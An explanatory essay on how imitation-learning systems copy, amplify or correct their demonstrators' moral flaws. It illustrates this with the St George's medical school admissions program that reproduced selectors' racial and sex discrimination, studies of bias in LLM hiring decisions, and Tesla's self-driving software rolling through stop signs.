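# Which Moral Flaws of a Demonstrator an Imitating Agent Copies, Amplifies or Corrects

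## What it means to copy, amplify or correct a moral flaw

Imitation learning means learning how to act from someone else's example. Children pick up much of their conduct this way, and engineers use it to train chat assistants, robots and self-driving cars. The people who supply the examples have faults. A father might occasionally snap at a waiter when he is tired, and lie on every tax return. His son may pick up both habits, neither, or only the tax cheating. He may also outdo his father and lie to everyone. The outcome depends partly on the kind of fault and partly on how the learning works.

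### Demonstrators, imitators and their errors

A demonstrator is the person, group or model whose behavior, labels or ratings another agent learns from. The agent that learns is the imitator, or the student if it learns from another model's labels or outputs.

A random error varies from one occasion to the next with no consistent direction, like the father's bad moments with waiters. A systematic error goes the same way in every case of a certain kind, as in his tax returns. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes this distinction for people and models that label texts. Ambiguous wording or inconsistent judgment causes random errors in the labels. A labeler who always marks down one style of writing shifts the labels in one direction, and conclusions drawn from them can stay wrong no matter how large the sample is.

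Most imitators learn from many demonstrators, so it also matters how many of them make the same mistake. If one teacher in fifty always marks girls down and another always marks boys down, each has a systematic error, but the two errors roughly cancel in the pooled grades. If forty of the fifty mark girls down, nothing in the pool offsets their error. A systematic error that most of the demonstrators have in common is a shared error. For example, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that people without expertise in a subject often hold the same misconceptions about it.

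An imitator copies a flaw if it shows the flaw at about the same rate as the demonstrator. It amplifies the flaw if the flaw appears more often or in more situations, and corrects it if the flaw appears less often. A corrected flaw can therefore still be present. If a driver speeds on 40% of trips and software that learned from that driver speeds on 25%, the software has corrected the flaw. With many demonstrators, the comparison is with their average rate, so an imitator can correct a flaw and still behave worse than the best of them.

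Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, measure amplification as the gap between the bias in the original human data and the bias in a model's predictions. They keep the human data as the baseline even when later versions of the model train partly on the output of earlier ones. If they compared each version only with the previous one, a bias that grew a little each time could seem small even after the total increase had become large.

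### Two ways machines learn from people

Behavioral cloning means training an agent to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation and then take it. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, engineers collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (the rule that turns situations into actions), choose a measure of how much the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's, and adjust the policy to make that measure small. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the method to work by Pomerleau in 1988. Nothing in the procedure represents what the demonstrator was trying to do. If the operator of a robot arm drops the cup on every fifth attempt, the training treats all five attempts as examples to match.

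Language models are first trained in a very similar way. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the demonstrators are the many people who wrote the training text. A model with only this training, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, international plant-breeding rules and facts about the calendar. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models also reproduce whatever patterns are in their data, including misinformation and toxic language.

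Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To make an assistant, developers first fine-tune the base model on requests paired with good answers. OpenAI fine-tuned its early model InstructGPT on roughly 13,000 such demonstrations from human annotators. The model is still trained to predict the next word, so this is behavioral cloning again, with hand-picked demonstrators. The model can pick up their faults in addition to those in the web text it was first trained on.

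In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and mark the one they prefer. A reward model fitted to those choices gives each answer a score, which is used to predict which of two answers raters would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. According to Lambert, fine-tuning on examples adjusts the model word by word toward a specific response, whereas RLHF adjusts it based on which whole responses are better.

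The raters count as demonstrators even though they may never write an answer, because the model learns from their preferences. A person who would never flatter a stranger may still rate the more flattering answer as better. Even a weak preference can affect the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgment shifts under stress. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, the pooled preference moves by 3 points. Collecting more labels averages out independent errors but does not reduce this shift. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the size of any such effect in real systems.

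### The same rule corrects one flaw and amplifies another

Suppose a cashier gives each customer too much change, and the customer can return the extra or keep it. Keeping it is wrong. An imitator watches a thousand customers, and 300 of them keep the money.

One kind of imitator performs each act at the same rate as the demonstrator. If the demonstrator keeps the money 30% of the time, so does this imitator, and it has copied the flaw. Another kind always performs the act it saw most often. It returns the money every time, so it has corrected the flaw completely, though nobody told it that keeping the money was wrong.

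Suppose now that 600 of the thousand customers keep the money. The proportional imitator errs 60% of the time, so it again copies the flaw. The imitator that always picks the most common act now errs every time.

Developers can adjust a language model to fall anywhere between these two extremes with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to one. A temperature of 1 gives proportional sampling, and a temperature near 0 almost always gives the most common act. At 0.5, a flaw with a 30% probability falls to 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%, and one with a 60% probability rises to about 69%.

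| Share of demonstrations that are wrong | Sampling in proportion | Temperature 0.5 | Always the commonest act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |

Taori and Hashimoto use a similar case. A set of photographs shows female health workers, two thirds labeled as nurses and one third as doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that samples its labels keeps the two-thirds share, while a model built to be right as often as possible labels every one of them a nurse. The second model is right 67% of the time, against 56% for the sampler, so accuracy and fairness do not always improve together.

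Training can push a model in the same direction as a low temperature. In *Beyond Sharpening*, Fan (2026) trained a small language model on math problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. On a standard test, errors that a majority vote over the model's own answers would have fixed fell from 16.5% to 11.1%. Errors where the model could produce the right answer but more often produced a wrong one rose slightly, from 15.6% to 16.8%. This is a small rise in one small model, but it happened even though training rewarded only correct final answers.

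The 50% threshold holds only when there are two possible acts. If 40% of people do the right thing and the other 60% are split evenly among three wrong acts, the right act is still the most common, and an imitator that follows the most common act will always be right. A wrong act becomes the most common only when enough people make the same error, which is why shared errors are the dangerous ones.

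What an imitator learns by copying the most common act in each kind of situation also depends on which situations it can tell apart. Suppose two people each lie in 30% of their conversations. The erratic liar lies at random. The selective liar lies to every stranger but never to friends, and 30% of his conversations are with strangers. The imitator learns complete honesty from the erratic liar. If it can distinguish strangers from friends, it learns to lie to every stranger from the selective liar, and so lies in 30% of conversations overall. If it cannot, it learns to be honest with everyone, because the selective liar is honest in most of his conversations. If 60% of those conversations had been with strangers, an imitator that could not tell the two groups apart would have learned to lie to friends as well.

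### What makes something a flaw

A trainee surgeon might pick up a teacher's clumsy way of tying knots, or habit of giving less pain relief to patients of one race. The arithmetic above applies equally to both. The unequal pain relief is a moral flaw because it breaks a standard for how people should treat one another, while the clumsy knot-tying is a flaw of skill.

Researchers have to choose that standard themselves, because data on what demonstrators do can't show which of their acts were wrong, and they have chosen quite differently. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and counts an error when a model fails to affirm a right for people of some social group. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) measures a model's error as its distance from the average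 moral rating that people in each country gave in surveys. If most respondents in a country would deny some group a basic right, a model that agreed with them would score well on the survey measure, even though the first paper would count its answer as an error.

Developers who train on pooled ratings also apply a standard, usually without writing it down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that reward learning can act as a "hidden social welfare function", a rule for combining different people's preferences with no theory of whose preferences should count. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that ratings can contain unresolved disagreement about values as well as plain mistakes. In the 30% example, following the majority removes an error if the 30% were careless, but takes a side in a moral disagreement if they held a considered view.

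Philosophers have a long-running dispute of this kind about inaction. In *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, the psychologist Baron (1994) defends a consequentialist model, in which the best decision is the one with the best expected consequences for people's goals, and he calls systematic departures from such a model errors or biases. In an experiment he describes, people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. When asked for the highest vaccine death rate they would accept, most people answered well below 9 in 10,000, and the reluctant ones averaged about 5. Someone with that limit would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 children in 10,000 and leave their child facing a 10 in 10,000 risk. Baron argues that the child, who wants to live, has no reason to want a parent who decides like that.

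Many philosophers reject the standard behind this verdict. Consequentialists hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. James Rachels defended the consequentialist side with a famous pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Most people struggle to see Jones as any better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan objected that a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and a great deal in another. Warren Quinn argued that a person's right not to be harmed takes more to override than a right to be helped, even if an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting-die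 are equally bad.

Evidence about how people judge has not settled the dispute over the distinction between doing and allowing harm. *Doing, Allowing, Framing* (Colombo, 2024) describes how framing research has cast doubt on the intuitions behind the distinction, because people's answers change when the same choice is described differently. The answers are also hard to interpret, since a person who refuses to harm one to save several may be following a moral rule or may simply prefer to do nothing. Gawronski and colleagues tried to separate these two motives with dilemmas that swap the roles of acting and not acting. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) critically examines that attempt.

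Suppose people choose inaction in 60% of such dilemmas and a model trained on their writing chooses it in 80%. By Baron's standard, the model has amplified a bias. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it would accept the same percentages but might say the model has corrected a weakness that led people to act too often.

### Errors the imitator adds

Some of an imitator's bad behavior does not come from the demonstrator. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of recovery from the edge. When a driving policy cloned from these recordings drifts slightly, it encounters a view it hardly trained on, responds badly and drifts further. Researchers call the mismatch covariate shift and the result compounding errors. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) lists several ways this can start, including too few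 demonstrations and information that the imitator cannot observe. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the contrasting case, in which the demonstrations are poor and even perfect imitation of them gives poor results.

The remedies differ as well. A method called DAgger lets the imitator act, asks the demonstrator what to do in the situations the imitator reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. This helps with drift, but if the demonstrator passes cyclists too closely, the method also adds new examples of that flaw.

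Checking what the demonstrator did in the same situation can show whether an agent copied a flaw or added an error. A car that drifts out of its lane and hits a cyclist has added an error, while one that passes cyclists as closely as its drivers did has copied their flaw. The check works less well for RLHF, because a model in training can produce answers unlike any that the raters compared, and the reward model has to estimate their scores. If a bad one scores highly, the cause may be the raters' taste, carried over to a new kind of case, or an error in the reward model's estimate, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings already collected.

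## A medical school's admissions program that reproduced its selectors' discrimination

In 1979, human assessors at St George's Hospital Medical School in London and a computer program that imitated them each did a first screening of the school's applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and an assessor himself, had written the program and found that its results matched the assessors' 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all of the first screening. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated breaches of Britain's race discrimination law, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions.

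### How the program worked

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected about three quarters of its applicants at the first screening, on the written form alone, and about 70% of the people it interviewed received an offer. Reading the forms took a lot of time, which Franglen wanted to save. He also thought his colleagues were inconsistent and hoped a program would apply the same rules to every applicant.

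Franglen studied how he and the other assessors made their choices and wrote rules to match. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how he kept modifying the program until its results came close to the panel's. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, lists the case, although Franglen adjusted the program by hand and it did not learn statistically. He had the same aim as behavioral cloning, which was to match the demonstrators' decisions.

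The assessors had been marking down women and people with non-European names, so rules that matched their decisions did the same. The program inferred race, which the application form did not ask about, from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost 3 points on average for being women.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the penalties at work in late 1986, when he found an administrator, William Evans, running the program. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, which gave a score of 19, and then as a non-white woman, which gave 37. Lower scores were better, and Evans explained that the man would get an interview and the woman would not. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties.

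The next day Collier wrote to the commission with Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at the school who had worked with him on racism in medicine. The commission investigated and concluded that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Lowry and Macpherson mention several facts in St George's favor. They thought the program only reflected the selectors' existing bias. About 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, though Lowry and Macpherson found this comparison more worrying than reassuring because it made them wonder what the other schools were doing. St George's cooperated fully with the inquiry, tried to contact people it might have wronged, and offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. The commission could have served a formal notice on the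 school but decided not to.

### Why a formula can beat the expert it imitates

Franglen had good reason to expect consistency to help. Psychologists had been building "models of the judge", which were formulas fitted to predict an expert's past judgments from the same information the expert had seen. When they used such a formula in place of the expert, it was often more accurate than the expert.

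Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg built a model of each psychologist by calculating the weights on the test's 11 scales that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with those diagnoses (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and the typical model's had 0.31. 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time.

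These are small gains, and Goldberg's equations show where they come from:

- judge's accuracy = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²)
- model's accuracy = *G* × *Re*

*Re* measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the test scores predicts the diagnosis. *G* measures how closely the judge's weighted sum tracks that best one. *Rs* measures how well the model predicts the judge, and it falls when the judge is erratic. *C* measures any real insight the judge has that a weighted sum misses. For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *Re* 0.46, *Rs* 0.77 and *C* 0.08. Replacing the psychologist with the model removes *Rs*, which raises accuracy by about 0.072, but it also removes the insight, which lowers it by about 0.046. The model is slightly more accurate because these psychologists lost more through inconsistency than they gained through insight.

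If a judge gives weight to something irrelevant, such as a surname, *G* falls. *G* is in both equations, so the model's accuracy falls along with the judge's. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 book that a formula can smooth out a judge's moods, and the quirks of individual judges if it draws on several, but will repeat any misconception they share. Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. Averaging removed most of the random error, and a model of the average did no better than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35).

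In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared five such studies, and the models predicted better than the judges in all of them. One study concerned graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, though this figure rests on only 23 people. A model of the committee reached 0.25. Weights picked at random, with only their direction fixed in advance, reached 0.39, and equal weights reached 0.48. It seems that the committee's particular weights contributed very little, and that most of the benefit came from applying some reasonable set of weights every time.

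Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which items to consider and knowing which way each should count, but bad at adding them up. At St George's the prejudice was in the steps Dawes left to people. The assessors had let surname and birthplace count against applicants, and adding the items up more accurately does not correct that.

### Did the program copy the prejudice or amplify it?

The figure of 60 applicants a year is for the program. Determining whether the program amplified the assessors' prejudice would require the same figure for the assessors, which neither Lowry and Macpherson nor IEEE Spectrum gives. Both give the 90 to 95% agreement, which IEEE Spectrum treats as the share of matching gradings and Lowry and Macpherson call a correlation.

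Agreement of this kind is a poor test for prejudice, even on IEEE Spectrum's reading. If the penalties had been deleted from the program, up to 60 more people a year would have gained an interview and, with the number of interviews unchanged, up to 60 others would have lost one. At most 120 of 2,000 decisions, or 6%, would have changed, so the program would still have agreed with the panel at least 84% of the time. The school was already accepting disagreement on 5 to 10% of applicants, which could have hidden penalties somewhat larger or smaller than the panel's own. Franglen was checking his program against the people whose prejudice it had inherited, whereas Goldberg could check his models against diagnoses.

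One remark by Franglen hints that the program was milder than something before it. When Collier told him that it was illegal and had to stop, Franglen answered, "It used to be worse." He may have meant the human assessors or an earlier version of the program.

Removing random error also changes which applicants a prejudice hurts. Suppose, for simplicity, that high scores are good and that a woman's application puts her 2 points above the cutoff for an interview. A 3-point penalty for being a woman leaves her 1 point below it. If the human selectors' random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, they will still let her through about 37% of the time. A program with the same penalty and no random error never will. If she starts 4 points above the cutoff, the selectors let her through about 63% of the time and the program always does. The 50% threshold from the cashier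 example applies here too.

| Points above the bar before any penalty | Selectors, no penalty | Selectors, penalty of 3 | Program, no penalty | Program, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 37% | 9% | never | never |
| 2 | 75% | 37% | always | never |
| 4 | 91% | 63% | always | always |

For the woman at 2 points, the penalty lowers her chance of an interview by 38 percentage points with human selectors and by 100 with the program. For the woman at 4 points, it lowers her chance by 28 percentage points with human selectors and not at all with the program. The same is true of the woman just below the bar, whom the program would reject whatever her sex.

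If applicants are spread evenly around the bar, these differences cancel out, and the penalty turns away as many women under the program as under the human selectors. The program then copies the total amount of discrimination exactly but distributes it differently. Everyone it turns away for being a woman is between 0 and 3 points above the bar. Those women had a chance with the human selectors and have none with the program, so in this sense the program amplifies the flaw for them and corrects it for everyone else.

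Luck is much less likely to offset the 15-point penalty for a non-European name. The penalty puts an applicant who was 10 points above the bar 5 points below it, and with the same made-up noise, human selectors would let that person through only about 5% of the time. So replacing human selectors with a program probably changed less for these applicants than for white women close to the bar.

The program probably copied the panel's prejudice at about its original strength and applied it more rigidly. Collier writes that many of the staff were racist and sexist, so some may not have been. Before 1982, an applicant might have been assessed by someone unprejudiced, or by a prejudiced assessor who was more lenient that day.

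### Prejudice in writing

One benefit of turning the prejudice into code was that people could now prove it. Collier had the program score the same application twice, changing only the sex and race. This test can't be done cleanly with a human assessor, who will remember the form from the first reading. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant at British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had written its biases into a program.

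Evidence about the other schools was much weaker. Burke and Collier had already accused several of them of racist and sexist selection in an article. But as Lowry and Macpherson point out, the share of students with non-European names is little evidence of discrimination unless one also knows the share among applicants, and nobody was collecting that figure. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form so that schools could monitor themselves. The selectors and the program had guessed applicants' race even when it was hidden from the selectors, and hiding it had made the guessing hard to detect.

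Still, the code had been available to read for years. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised the problem in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential, in case Collier heard of it. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review at which staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Franglen was right about where the rules came from, but that was why the program reproduced the selectors' discrimination. Many other staff did not know what the program contained, and the commission criticized them for it.

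### Language models as recruiters

Nobody can find a line in a large language model that adds 15 points for a surname, but anyone can repeat Collier's experiment on one. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) did so with 14 models, giving each 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level job postings. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the models, like Franglen's program, had no random variation that might let someone through.

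The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave a yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black ones. Gao and colleagues take their human baseline from a 2022 field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. Within the same employer and occupation, real recruiters favored White names by 1.6 points. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the experiment's overall gap at 2.1 points. The model therefore amplified the human bias a little by the first figure and copied it almost exactly by the second.

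None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Four showed no clear gap and nine favored Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, though two of those nine results could be chance, given how many models were tested. The results for sex look similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with results favored women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

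Gao and colleagues think the change comes from the stages of training after the base model. This is plausible, since a base model should show the old pattern. But they did not test any model before and after those stages, and the evidence for the old pattern comes from a single 2023 model. They also don't regard the reversal as a success, since a recruiter who favors Black applicants over otherwise identical White ones is still treating people differently because of race.

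The older bias still appears in pay recommendations. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports models that were up to three times more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as better qualified, but recommended paying her less. Some models offered her about 89 cents for each dollar they offered the man. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of each of 2,484 résumés, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1 to 3% higher for the male versions.

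Some of that gap comes from wording. Keita and colleagues had used adjectives like "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones, because people often describe men and women this way. When they used identical descriptions on 300 of the résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior expert. Developers may have trained their models harder against bias in hiring than in setting pay, which would explain why one bias reversed and the other remained, though neither study tests this.

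## Self-driving software trained on drivers who do not stop at stop signs

Traffic law in the United States requires a complete stop at a stop sign, but many drivers slow down, look both ways and roll through. Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), has also rolled through stop signs. At first it did so because engineers had programmed it to, and anyone with access to the code could have found the rule, as at St George's. A later version had no such rule and learned to drive from video of people driving.

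### The rolling stop that engineers wrote

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to the customers who were testing FSD. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the update let a car pass through an all-way stop, an intersection where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without stopping first. Seven conditions had to hold:

- the owner had switched the function on
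- the intersection was an all-way stop
- the car was already moving at less than 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars nearby
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- it had a good enough view on the approach
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

If any of these failed, the car came to a full stop. The engineers had limited this human habit to slow, quiet intersections, so on paper the software had a milder form of the flaw than many drivers. Owners got the function by choosing a driving style. Futurism describes three, "Chill", "Average" and "Assertive", and the car's description of the last two included the warning that the car "may perform rolling stops".

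The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, met Tesla about the "rolling stop" function on January 10 and 19, 2022. On January 20 Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars by sending them an update that switched the function off. It knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* calls the recall proactive, but the decision came a day after the second meeting and looks more like a concession to the regulator.

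Incomplete stops continued. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars that had the test version of FSD, and Fortune (2023) lists failing to stop completely at stop signs among the reasons. The software still relied heavily on rules engineers had written by hand.

### The rolling stop that the software learned

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running the unreleased version 12 of Tesla's self-driving software. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, sat beside him. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* that, according to Musk, version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had almost none of it. Version 12 had no line of code for stopping at stop signs or slowing down for speed bumps. The software had learned to imitate human drivers from video recorded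 by Tesla's cars.

At one intersection, the car slowed for a stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said that, in data Tesla had analyzed, only 0.5% of people actually stopped at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had "artificially" trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted, but that training evidently hadn't worked everywhere yet.

The 0.5% figure is ambiguous. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first says that barely 5% of drivers stop completely, and his companion corrects him, saying that 0.5% come to a complete halt "at all stop signs". This could mean that 0.5% of drivers stop fully every time. A driver who stops fully at a random 59% of signs has about a 0.5% chance of stopping fully at ten in a row. If all drivers were like that, a full stop would be the most common behavior, and an imitator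 that copied the most common behavior would stop fully every time.

But an imitator that averaged the drivers' speeds would still roll. If 59% of them stop and the rest go through at 5 mph, the average is about 2 mph, which hardly any of them drove. The car did roll, and Tesla thought it needed special training, so the simpler reading of the figure, that almost everybody rolls almost every time, is probably right. The calculations below assume that reading.

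### Why choosing good drivers does not remove the habit

Tesla trained its self-driving software on selected examples of its customers' driving. According to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk that the blogger Philip Greenspun quotes, the project had analyzed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars by early 2023. A Tesla employee named Shroff said the result would not be only as good as the average driver, because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Human labelers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

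Grading clips can filter out faults that only some drivers have. If one driver in ten cuts corners, the labelers can discard those clips. But five-star Uber drivers roll through stop signs too. Suppose 1,000 drivers send in clips, 5 of them stop fully, and the labelers keep the best 100. If stopping fully is unrelated to driving smoothly and attentively, drivers who stop fully will still make up 0.5% of the chosen 100 on average. Even if all five are chosen, the other 95 roll through. Passengers may also find a roll more comfortable than a full stop, in which case the five-star standard penalizes drivers who obey the law. Pooling more drivers doesn't help, because it cancels only errors that go in different directions.

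Grading each clip on whether the car came to a full stop can work. Someone who knows the law picks out the clips in which the wheels stopped turning and trains the software on those alone, or keeps all the clips and gives the full stops more weight. If 0.5% of the stops are full stops and each counts *w* times as much as a rolling stop, full stops make up 0.005*w* / (0.005*w* + 0.995) of the weighted data.

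| Weight on each full stop | Full stops as a share of the weighted data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% |
| 199 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 3,781 | 95% |

An imitator that always picks the most common action stops at every sign once the weight exceeds 199. An imitator that picks actions in proportion to how common they are still rolls through about one sign in six at a weight of 1,000.

A million clips of stop signs would contain only 5,000 full stops, and weights this large would make anything else those 5,000 clips have in common count a thousand times as much too. People may stop fully mainly when another car is coming. The software could then learn to stop for the other car and keep rolling through empty intersections. To avoid this, whoever chooses the clips needs clips of full stops at empty intersections, or drivers willing to record them.

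Tesla Oracle (2023), a Tesla fan site, reports Musk as saying that the company fixed bad decisions in version 12 by adding more video of good drivers in the same scenario. The special training for stop signs presumably worked this way. It depended on someone knowing what the law requires, since nothing in a million recordings marks the 5,000 full stops as correct. Software designed to infer the drivers' goals might well infer that they wanted to cross safely without stopping.

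### Is a careful rolling stop harmless?

Brad Templeton (2022), in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, thought the 2022 recall was a mistake. He argues that rolling through a deserted intersection is safe. He points out that many countries hardly use stop signs and rely on yield signs and roundabouts, where nobody has to stop if the way is clear. He says these countries have better safety records than America. At the speed Tesla allowed, a car can stop in 1.1 feet. The FSD prototype regularly did far more dangerous things.

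The 1.1 feet is about right for hard braking on a dry road, but it leaves out the distance the car travels before the brakes go on. A car at 5.6 mph covers about 4 feet in half a second. On ice with a tenth of the grip, it then needs another 11 feet to stop.

Yield signs are also an imperfect comparison. People approaching a yield sign know that others may not stop, whereas people at an all-way stop may step out because they expect the car to stop. According to Green Car Reports, several states let cyclists roll through stop signs, but none is known to let cars do so.

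A commenter on Templeton's post quotes the safety analyst Philip Koopman, who raises a different objection. Koopman says people who chose a profile with rolling stops did not know exactly what the car would do until the recall report came out, yet they would have been liable if it had hit a child. He thinks a car should not decide to break the law without its driver's approval each time. Templeton accepts that many users didn't know about the function, but replies that they had knowingly agreed to test a prototype that could do thousands of illegal and dangerous things, and that this one differed only in being deliberate.

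The most serious problem is that two of the seven conditions depended on the cameras. If the cameras miss a child at the curb, the software registers an empty intersection and rolls through. A full stop would give the cameras more time to detect the child and the child more time to see the car. Templeton correctly replies that a total failure of perception is dangerous anywhere on the road, but people usually cross at intersections.

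His case is fairly good for the rolling-stop function Tesla's engineers wrote but much weaker for the one version 12 learned. The programmed car rolled only at slow intersections with a clear view. An imitator has no such conditions, so if the recorded drivers roll past blind corners, it will learn to do that too.

### Investigations since 2025

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD switched on. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers about 2.9 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concern cars that drove into an intersection against a red light or moved into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. At least some of the cars that crashed after running a red light had apparently stopped first, then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection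 in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

That same month, drivers reported on social media that a new, more aggressive setting could take cars above the speed limit, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). NHTSA asked Tesla about the setting. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* cites reports of cars going at least 15 mph over the limit and failing to stop at stop signs.

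When NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions on December 3, 2025, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under a standing federal order and 4 media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked what color the system took the traffic light to be in each crash and what it was planning to do. Tesla obtained an extension to February 23, 2026, for some of the answers and told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand (Tesla, 2026). In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up another investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility. Electrek reported at the time that the traffic-violation investigation was still running separately.

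In the newest case, NHTSA opened a file on October 9, 2026, on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists four incidents, with no crashes. Three of the four come from social media videos that the petitioner supplied. Days later, Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that the agency had not decided whether to grant the petition and start a full investigation. The agency has 120 days from receiving the petition to decide, and Fred Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) puts the deadline at about January 21, 2027.

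Neither the investigation nor the petition shows that Tesla's cars broke the law because human drivers do. Imitation is an unlikely explanation for the red-light violations because, although people run red lights, few stop at one and then drive through while it is still red. The cars more likely misread the signals, and the repeated failures in Joppa suggest that something about that intersection caused the errors. Musk also had to intervene during his demonstration when the car nearly ran a red light.

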